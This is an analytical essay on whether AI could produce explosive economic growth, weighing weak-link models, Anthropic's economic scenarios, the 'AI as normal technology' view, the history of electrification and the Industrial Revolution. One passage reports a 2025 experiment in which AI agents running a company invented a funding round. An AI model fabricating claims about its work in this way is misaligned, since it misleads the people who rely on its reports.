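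Jones and Tonetti's own checks show that their results depend heavily on the automation rates ChatGPT reported. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding almost disappears. Other estimates have changed between versions of the work. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February put the lead at 5 points or more, while the version from late March puts it at 3 or more across industries. In a February talk, which Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarizes, Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation, compared with 87% in March. Jones's slides from May raise the growth rate that the faster simulation reaches by 2040 from just under 10% to 13%.

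This makes the dates in the simulations much less reliable, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of weak links, which depends only on cost shares and an elasticity. The finding that growth accelerates gradually is more reliable than any particular date, but it still rests on the assumption that the rate at which firms have automated tasks since 1950, or the rate in the computer industry, is a fair guide to AI.

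### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion without relying on any one model. They are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, and they accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but they doubt whether the conditions for it will hold in the next 10 to 15 years.

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how rich a country might become, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. The exercise is a useful check on casual talk of double-digit growth, because most people would hesitate to predict a tenfold increase, but it doesn't show that such an increase is impossible.

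They list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth, and argue that all of them have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

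The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to what people buy. If AI makes legal advice and software almost free, people will spend the savings on other things, such as houses on scarce land or the company of a human caregiver. Growth then depends on how quickly the supply of those things can increase.

Requiring all five assumptions seems too strict. The fifth isn't necessary in Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, where digital workers produce 30% growth without any new technology. The first two matter most. If AI automated nearly everything within a few years, and people kept buying what it produced, growth could pass 10% for a while.

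Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records his stake of $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Three other people bet a further $250,000 between them at the same odds. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person after inflation is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. The population figure includes only human beings.

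At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet tests whether growth will be explosive, but it is a poor test of the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12% a year, even though his forecast would be badly wrong.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Moll and Imas point out that even an AI company's own model produces double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) built that model for Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. It has weak links too, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.5. Its scenarios differ in how much AI can do by the start of 2030, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

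| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | varies | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | varies | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
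| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | about 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, growth in the model would be 2%. The substantial scenario is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The extreme scenario would win MacAskill his bet, since its 15.4% growth is a logarithmic rate equal to about 16.6% in ordinary terms, which is high enough even after allowing for population growth. So a model with weak links can still produce a year of explosive growth if automation is fast enough. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that people do with AI rises about 21-fold in three and a half years.

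Almost none of that growth comes from faster research. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on new ideas adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, though they say their model leaves out important feedback and probably understates the effect. The supply of capital matters more. The extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21% if the economy is slow to add capital, and rises to 43% if capital can expand freely.

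The scenarios come without probabilities, so the fact that only one of the three reaches double-digit growth is not evidence that such growth is unlikely. They also stop at 2030 and leave out robots. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what AI is already doing, and more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

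Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on survey answers from American adults. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, including building working software, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The median result was 5.3% growth, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The respondents are not experts on AI, but their answers show that someone can expect very capable AI and still forecast single-digit growth.

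### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Critics of the weak-link argument mostly accept its arithmetic but doubt that past data apply to machines that might eventually do every task. Dominic Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago.

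Coey suggests several changes to the model. Companies could aim their research at whatever task was holding up production, instead of improving all machines at once as the model assumes. AI could improve itself, which the model cannot represent because it has only one stock of ideas for everything. Companies could also invest directly in digital workers, so the supply of labor would grow faster.

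The last suggestion is the most damaging because it removes the scarce input. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same argument, but it works only for tasks that digital workers can do. The first suggestion is less convincing. Companies have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive work, and the historical data already reflect their efforts, yet care and teaching have remained hard to automate. The past will be a poor guide if AI makes research into automating this work much more productive, but the two sides disagree about whether it will. Coey admits that proposing these changes is far easier than building a model with them.

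The blogger Bayesian Investor objects more simply that the elasticity between tasks matters only while people do some of the essential ones. Once machines can do them all, the supply of human labor stops limiting output, whether the elasticity is 0.2 or 0.9. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations when the last weak links disappear, so the disagreement is about when that will happen.

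The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster simulation. The blogger notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and points to METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks.

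METR's finding is good evidence that office work may be automated faster than past rates suggest, but it doesn't extend to physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now mainly need more computing, more data and ordinary hardware engineering, but Erdil's forecast for 2027 is robots that can fold laundry. If general-purpose robots arrive ten years later than Bayesian Investor expects, office work alone would have to produce the growth until then, and Jones and Tonetti put it at only a third of GDP.

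Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to remain after 2030, most likely energy. An energy shortage would slow growth in the same way as a shortage of nurses, but a society can respond by investing in more power plants. It can't invest in machines to replace nurses until robots can do their job.

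## The view that AI will spread through the economy as slowly as steam and electricity

Weak links hold growth down because machines can't yet do certain work. Even when a machine can do the work, a hospital or a law firm may need years to make use of it, which could also keep growth low. People who hold this view think that what matters most is how long people and organizations take to change, and that the Industrial Revolution is a good guide to how long that will be with AI.

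### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, and offer this as a median outcome without giving probabilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

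They separate several stages that people tend to treat as one. They use "invention" for the development of new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for turning those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products and, finally, rearrange their work around them. The table shows the programming example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, alongside the electrification of factories.

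| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generators and motors | Large language models |
| Products | Motors and power that a factory can buy | A code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | Owners attach motors to their old machinery | People make simple apps for themselves |
| Adaptation | Firms build new factories around the motors | Extreme personalization, with software to fit each user |

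Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not by itself speed up the others. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but Narayanan warns that it doesn't show whether a product built on the model is useful.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak. It is about organizations, so one model release should do little to strengthen or weaken it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them began to accept the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

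### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position on November 10, 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will.

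STABL's founders chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed society. In one corner are people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, including many heads of AI companies. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The founders take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and say that few others do.

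Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. People who expect AI to cure most diseases soon are thinking about drug discovery, while skeptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly a drug is discovered. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

The 2026 restatement is more open to fast change than the 2025 original. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. The four theses of 2026 identify what will set the pace of change but include no estimate in years. The founders also say they take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research, and they plan to measure progress toward it. And if institutions are bottlenecks that people can redesign, people can partly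 choose how long the delay lasts.

### Why factories gained little from their first motors

The usual evidence for a long delay comes from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, which compared computers with electric power. In History News Network's retelling of his account, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

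A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Belts and shafts carried power from it to the machines, so owners built several floors around the engine. The first electric motors changed little of this layout. Some owners put a motor where the engine had been, while others used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shaft for a group of machines.

Much larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have lighter walls and a single floor. Managers could place machines in the order they were used, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

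*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traced the effect in American statistics. TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

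Electricity was expensive until utilities cut their rates during the First World War, but David and Wright attribute much of the delay in adopting it to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old plant, whose building is already paid for, makes a roll of cloth for $80. An electric plant makes the same roll for $60, plus $30 toward the cost of a new building. The owner keeps the old plant because $80 is less than $90. A newcomer with an electric plant would have to charge $90, so it can't compete either. When the old plant wears out, replacing it with another of the same kind would bring the cost to $110 a roll, so everyone builds electric plants instead.

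The surge had other causes besides electricity. The end of mass immigration made labor scarce, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to reorganize work. In a passage reprinted as *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that the breadth of the surge may owe more to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones than to any particular technology.

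The surge was also smaller in the private economy as a whole, where TFP rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, compared with 76% in manufacturing. Growth of 2% a year is excellent by historical standards but nowhere near explosive.

American electrification is weak evidence for how long AI will take to spread. British industry started late, and Parliament set up a national electricity board only in 1926. Yet by the end of the 1930s British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones did, because they could copy methods that others had already worked out. David and Wright themselves warned against predicting the spread of computers from the curve for electricity. Erik Brynjolfsson put the delay between electric motors and large productivity gains at 30 to 40 years in a conversation that Paul Krugman published as *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*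 But he also helped write *We Must Act Now*, so he evidently doesn't think AI has to take that long.

A slow start is also poor evidence that AI's later effects will be slow. The blog post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. American electrification supports the objection, since its strongest decade came after thirty years of weak effects.

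### New products and new demand

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and historian at Oxford, doubts that reorganizing existing work would be enough. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he imagined a world that had done nothing since 1800 except automate. It would have productive farms and cheap cloth, but no airplanes, antibiotics or computers. DLD News reported that at a 2025 conference in Munich he contrasted the automatic elevator, which only replaced elevator operators, with the telescope, which let people do something new.

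If Frey is right, AI's effect on growth depends on whether it helps create new industries. He doubted that it would in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), saying that adding data and computing power was gradually ceasing to work and that AI needed new ideas. He cited Go, where amateurs beat the best programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions. An AI system has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which makes it harder to argue that AI can only repeat what it has seen. But solving the problem doesn't show that AI can create new industries, and Frey still advised readers not to expect miracles when Partridge interviewed him in late November for *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026).

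Frey also expects a delay that computers mostly avoided. A spreadsheet calculates reliably, but an AI system can produce a convincing document that contains false claims, so somebody has to check it. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this checking the verification tax. The gain is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking. If a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract and three to check one that AI wrote, even an instant draft makes the lawyer only about 1.7 times as productive.

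Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers became about 19% slower. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. His point about responsibility is less dated. When the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations in 2026, its opponents found the errors, and the firm had to answer for them.

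In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a technology stops driving growth once the problem is solved. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Yet electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. Coyle expects AI to follow the pattern that Baumol saw in farming, while people spend more on relationships and handmade things.

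This is a good argument against expecting AI companies to make up most of the economy. It is a weaker argument against fast growth, because electricity's 2% share doesn't measure how much of the other 98% depends on it. Coyle's argument also doesn't rule out very fast growth in the years before AI's share of spending falls.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) raises a different problem in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Large-scale automation would increase the share of output that goes to investment, shrinking the consumer market and potentially the reward for improving AI. But a smaller share of a growing economy can still be a larger market. If consumption fell immediately from 80% of output to 58%, and output grew by 30% a year, consumption would pass its old level within 15 months.

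It is unclear whether Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on the causes of sustained growth, expects AI to spread as slowly as steam and electricity did. In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), he said that predicting AI's effects now would be like asking Thomas Newcomen how steam would change the world, and he gave no date when asked how long those effects would take. He is optimistic about AI but doesn't expect it to create abundance. He also thinks GDP misses much of the value of free services such as WhatsApp. If AI adds many more of them, people's lives could improve faster than GDP figures show.

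### Whether AI could do the reorganizing

The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI might be able to redesign a factory and teach people to work in it, which an electric motor couldn't do. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan himself describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions should also be able to plan a company's reorganization.

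Training delays would shrink the most. David and Wright think the 1920s went better in America than in Britain partly because American high schools turned out workers who could easily learn new routines. AI doesn't require a generation of such graduates, because every copy of a system starts with the same skills. It can also teach the new procedures to people who keep their jobs.

Redesign should become faster too, but it is less clear by how much. AI can draft a new procedure for handling insurance claims and write the software for it in a day, but the company still has to run the procedure to find out whether it works, because there is no known right answer to check it against. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.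 A 2025 experiment by the journalist Evan Ratliff, who started a company staffed by five AI agents, was closer to reorganization. According to Aventine's summary, the agents built a product, but they also invented a funding round and spent two hours planning a staff retreat. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Ratliff's trouble is better evidence that redesign is hard than that AI can't do it.

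New firms could avoid much of the delay in office work. In the cloth example, the old plant survived because its rival had to pay for a building. A new accounting firm that runs on AI needs hardly any building, so it can undercut established firms as soon as its running costs are lower. It still has to win customers. If such firms began with 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would pass half in a little under six years. If their share grew by 50% a year, they would need almost ten. Both are much faster than electrification. In manufacturing, a newcomer still has to pay for a plant, so lower running costs alone are not enough to undercut established firms.

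Construction also takes time for old and new firms alike. Britain built most of its national grid quickly, between 1929 and 1933, but this was decades after the first generating stations. AI can improve the plans for a power plant, but people or machines still have to build it.

New firms must obey the same laws as old ones, including any state ban on AI giving legal advice. How soon people will trust AI is harder to predict. A good record should reduce the need for checking, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Governments could shorten many of these delays by changing the rules on who may sign a document or approve a treatment. They have less room to shorten clinical trials, because part of that time is spent waiting to see how a drug affects patients.

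## The view that the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence for a tenfold acceleration

People who reject the British timetable for AI often still cite the Industrial Revolution as a reason not to dismiss 20% growth just because it is hard to believe. Clancy calls the comparison misleading. He argues that the Industrial Revolution is a poor reason to expect such growth from AI, but he doesn't try to show that AI can't bring it.

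### Growth in single years

Clancy claims that when the Industrial Revolution began, economies fairly often had single years of growth at ten times their long-run average, and that a year of growth at ten times the world's long-run average is much rarer today. Someone in 1700 had therefore already lived through years of growth as fast as the later industrial economy's, whereas hardly anyone in a rich country today has seen a year of 20% growth.

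Both claims are plausible, but they follow largely from how low the old average was. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, which one decent harvest could produce, while ten times 2% is 20%. Suppose yearly growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 4 percentage points in both periods. Growth would then have passed 0.7% in about 44 years out of every 100 in the old economy, but would pass 20% only about once in 300,000 years in the modern one, even though the two economies are equally volatile.

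This is still a problem for the people Clancy is answering. If ten times the average was ordinary in one period and is nearly impossible in the other, "tenfold" doesn't describe the same kind of change in both.

### How Clancy gets 2.8%

Clancy therefore measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the old growth rate from the new one: 1.02 − 0.07 = 0.95 percentage points.
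2. Divide by the standard deviation of yearly growth in the old economy.
3. Multiply by the standard deviation in today's frontier economies (the richest and most technologically advanced), and add the result to their current growth rate.

In one line, this is

new rate = current rate + 0.95 × (modern standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation)

Clancy's result is about 2.8% a year. If the current rate is 2%, that is an increase of 0.8 points, which corresponds to modern swings about 84% as large as the old swings of 0.95 points. If modern swings were only half as large as the old ones, the result would be about 2.5%.

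Only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters. As long as growth is steadier now than it was before industrialization, the result must be below 2 + 0.95 = 2.95%. In effect, the method adds slightly less to today's rate than the one percentage point that the Industrial Revolution added to British growth.

Growth of 2.8% would still be a large change if it lasted. Incomes would double in 25 years instead of 35, and triple over a 40-year working life. According to Diane Coyle's article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. By Clancy's measure, an acceleration like Britain's would add slightly less than that, but the increase would be permanent.

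### Whether yearly swings are the right yardstick

Before industrialization, harvests and epidemics caused much of the variation in yearly growth. Wrigley (2003) observed in a British Academy lecture that people in wealthy countries now struggle to see the point of praying for daily bread, a prayer that made sense to most people in every pre-industrial generation.

If a bad harvest cuts income by 10% and a normal one restores it the next year, growth is −10% and then about +11%. The second figure is more than 150 times the long-run average, yet income is no higher than before the bad harvest. Growth of 1.02% a year, sustained for 50 years, makes people 66% richer. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes the change in England as decisive, with productivity growth rising from close to zero to nearly 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800.

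Someone in 1700 had seen plenty of good years but never fifty years in which the gains lasted. They would have found it hard to believe that gains could last that long, but the gains did last. Clancy's first claim therefore weakens the argument from disbelief less than it seems to.

Measuring the acceleration in standard deviations also makes a forecast of growth in 2040 depend on medieval weather, and it is hard to see why it should. If steadier weather had halved the yearly swings in medieval England's growth, the same Industrial Revolution would count as twice as many standard deviations. Clancy's answer for today would then rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, even though nothing about the steam engine or AI would be different.

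The comparison could instead use averages over 50 years or so, in which good and bad harvests cancel out. The Industrial Revolution is huge relative to the variation in those averages. But long averages have been steady in modern times too, and even the Great Depression is a temporary dip in Halperin's chart of American income. If averaging reduces the variation in both series by the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change, and neither does the 2.8% figure. To get 20%, long averages of modern growth would have to vary about 19 times as much as medieval ones did, which is very unlikely, especially since epidemics could disturb the medieval economy for generations.

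The repair supports Clancy's number but not the reason for using it, because the size of past fluctuations still doesn't explain how far a new technology can move the trend. Several other yardsticks give very different answers. The table applies each to a current growth rate of 2% for income per person, or 2.2% for total output.

| Measure of the British acceleration | Size | Same change today |
|---|---|---|
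| Standard deviations, income per person (Clancy) | | 2.8% |
| Percentage points, income per person (Clancy's growth rates) | +0.95 | 2.95% |
| Multiple, total output (Crafts, 1700–1760 to 1830–1856) | 3.5 times | 7.7% |
| Multiple, income per person (Clancy's growth rates) | 15 times | about 30% |
| Multiple, income per person (Halperin's rounder figures) | 100 times | 200% |

Nobody defends the last row, where the starting rate is almost zero. The row for total output deserves more attention than it gets, because explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's models comes largely from adding digital workers, and British output also grew partly because Britain had more workers. Growth in total output accelerated three- or fourfold, though a starting date before 1700 would probably make the acceleration larger.

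Only the negative half of Clancy's conclusion holds up. A tenfold acceleration is one of several readings of the British record, and it depends on treating the change in growth as a multiple of the earlier rate. That might be right if AI makes growth feed on itself, but the argument then rests on the theory of digital workers and automated research, and the Industrial Revolution adds little. Clancy's own estimate of 2.8% growth has much weaker support. It is also lower than the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, although they doubt explosive growth too.

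### One transition or a long acceleration

A longer history might provide more than one case. If growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution would be part of a longer acceleration, and there would be more reason to expect growth to keep speeding up. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a plot of world output against its doubling time in which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. The research group calls its analysis very crude and takes no position.

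Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined whether the data can support such a curve. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, started from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer. Larger populations have more ideas, better techniques feed still more people, and so growth speeds up as the world gets bigger. Garfinkel fitted population data to the equation

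population growth rate = a × P^b

where P is the population. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If b is 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate, and any value above zero means that growth accelerates.

Garfinkel began in 10,000 BC, added later data points one by one, and couldn't clearly distinguish b from zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was above zero, but mostly because of a single data point around the start of farming. Including the industrial era also makes b positive, but that proves little, because a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a positive b.

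The data are also very poor. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He mainly concludes that nobody knows much about growth before the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

He leans towards the one-off transition for other reasons. China was about as advanced as Britain and had something like 30 times as many people, yet it made very little technological progress during the same period. If population were the main source of acceleration, one would expect the breakthrough there. Garfinkel also points to South Korea, which for much of its history may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. Removing a barrier, such as bad institutions, can evidently raise growth a great deal without any long buildup. (Britain's own barriers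 included its shortage of land.)

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that a theory with a separate growth rate for each era has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth since 1500, where the data are best, looks like continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given population a boost unlikely to be repeated.

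David Roodman, who had modeled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, mostly agreed with Christiano. In his model, growth accelerates continuously but is subject to random shocks. When he reran it from 10,000 BC, growth took off before 1 AD in roughly a quarter of the runs. Because chance can shift the takeoff by so much, a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China is weak evidence for either side. But world output in 1820 was surprisingly high under the model, with about a 10% chance of a figure that extreme, and Roodman accepted that growth may well accelerate in separate episodes.

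### What a single event can show

Garfinkel thinks growth is more likely than not to jump at least once more, even if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition. He bases this only on the two jumps in this account, the first with farming and the second with industry. That record can't be used to date the next one, and the answer changes enormously with how one counts.

About 12,000 years separate the start of farming from the Industrial Revolution. At one jump per 12,000 years, the chance of another in the next century is less than 1%. Christiano instead expects jumps to depend on how much the economy has grown since the last one. If world output doubled about eight times between farming and industry, and now doubles every 35 years (Halperin's figure), the next century would contain almost three doublings, and the chance of a jump would be about 30%. Two events are too few to show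 whether the chance of a jump depends on elapsed time or on growth.

Past jumps in growth are also too few to show how large the next one would be. Open Philanthropy's summary of the case for explosive growth draws a more cautious conclusion from the history: growth has increased greatly before, so without a deeper understanding of what drives it, "it would be strange to rule out future increases". One event is enough to support that conclusion. Clark adds that the Industrial Revolution has defied simple explanation, which makes it even harder to tell whether the conditions for another exist. A one-off transition is also compatible with growth fading away. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be finite, and that people have already found most of them in the last 200 years.

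With so little evidence, forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting beliefs. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will need strong evidence about AI to expect 20% growth, and the Industrial Revolution should change that person's forecast only a little.

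### Tooze's objection to historical comparisons

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts such comparisons altogether. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who face an uncertain future tend to pick a story from the past that ended tolerably. Fascism lost, for example, and the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race. People who tell these stories seldom mention the ending, but it consoles them and their listeners, and they all underestimate how new their situation is.

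Tooze himself objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He thinks the economics are completely different because AI is funded through private greed, junk bonds and improvised finance. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

He doesn't discuss the Industrial Revolution, but it fits his pattern well. Most people know that it eventually made people much richer, so the comparison suggests a good outcome even when the speaker only means to describe the size of the change. However, *We Must Act Now*, written by economists, used the comparison to alarm people rather than console them.

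Tooze's point about motives can't settle how fast AI will make economies grow, because a comforting comparison can also be accurate. His point about novelty is stronger, but it applies to every number taken from the past. If AI really has no precedent, there is no more reason to expect 2.8% growth than 30%, and the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years is a less reliable guide too.

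## Starting from a poor, land-bound economy or from a rich, growing one

When the first cotton mills opened, Britain was short of farmland and its population was about to grow quickly. Neither is true of rich countries today. Britain's growth accelerated partly because it escaped the land shortage, and a modern economy can't do that again. But before incomes rose, extra output also supported more people, who came up with more ideas, and AI workers could restore that link between output and ideas.

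### How scarce land held incomes down

For most of history, better farming increased the population but hardly raised income per person, because land was scarce and the additional people absorbed the gains in output. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798.

Suppose land earns 30% of income and its area is fixed. The population grows by 1% a year, and people build enough tools and houses to keep pace. The inputs that earn the other 70% are growing by 1%, so output rises by 0.7% and output per person falls by 0.3%. In general,

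growth of income per person = productivity growth − (land's share × population growth)

With these numbers, people have to become 0.3% more productive every year just to stay as poor as they were.

Malthus expected the population to grow until it had used up any gain. When incomes rose, couples married earlier and fewer people died of hunger and disease. If a better plow raised productivity by 3%, the population could grow by about 10% before incomes fell back to their original level.

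### When English productivity began to grow

Nobody measured national output in the Middle Ages, but wage records survive. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses the price-adjusted wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of England's population to calculate productivity for each decade from 1250 to the 1860s.

Their method relies on the Black Death of 1348, which killed about a third of the population. The survivors had the same land and knew the same techniques, so the change in wages shows how strongly pay depended on the number of workers. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population. The calculation skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. If wages later rose above the level this relationship predicts, the excess came from better methods or more capital.

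Wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, almost entirely because plagues had left fewer workers. They fell as the population recovered, and in 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly the same as in 1300. Then the two began to rise together, which required higher productivity.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
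| 1810–1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| 1810–1860, if land had stayed as important as before | 16% | 11% to 20% |

Productivity growth in England most likely began around 1600, more than 150 years before the spinning jenny. This date is uncertain, since the simplest version of the model leaves a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including printing, wider literacy and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Although England was poor by modern standards when the machines arrived, its productivity had probably been growing slowly for generations.

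The third row of the table equals about 0.5% a year. Crafts found 0.46% for 1830–1856 by a very different method, so that figure looks fairly solid. The medieval estimates are more disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark found productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error in one of Clark's series. Their estimates assume that wages equalled what an extra worker produced, a strong assumption for a period when many people weren't free to leave their lords.

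### How much the escape from land added

For the years after 1760, the model also uses data on rents and capital. With many more workers and machines on the same land, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that production had come to depend less on land. They estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29% in 1860. (These weights can be larger than the share of income that landowners receive, which is one reason they exceed Crafts's 0.2 and the 30% in the example.)

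Land had supplied energy as well as food. Horses ate fodder, workers ate grain and fires burned wood. By 1850 coal provided 92% of the energy used in England and Wales, which was 75 times as much energy as firewood had provided in 1700. The paper credits the steam engine with this change. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine, so the shift away from energy grown on land began with coal fires. Trade probably also eased the demand for land, because Britain's mills used cotton grown abroad.

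England's population grew by about 1% a year between 1740 and 1860. If capital had grown only at that rate, then by a rough calculation the fall in land's weight from 0.54 to 0.29 would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in income per person. Capital grew faster than that. With Crafts's growth rates for 1830–1856 and the paper's weights for labor and capital, the same calculation gives a gain of about half a point.

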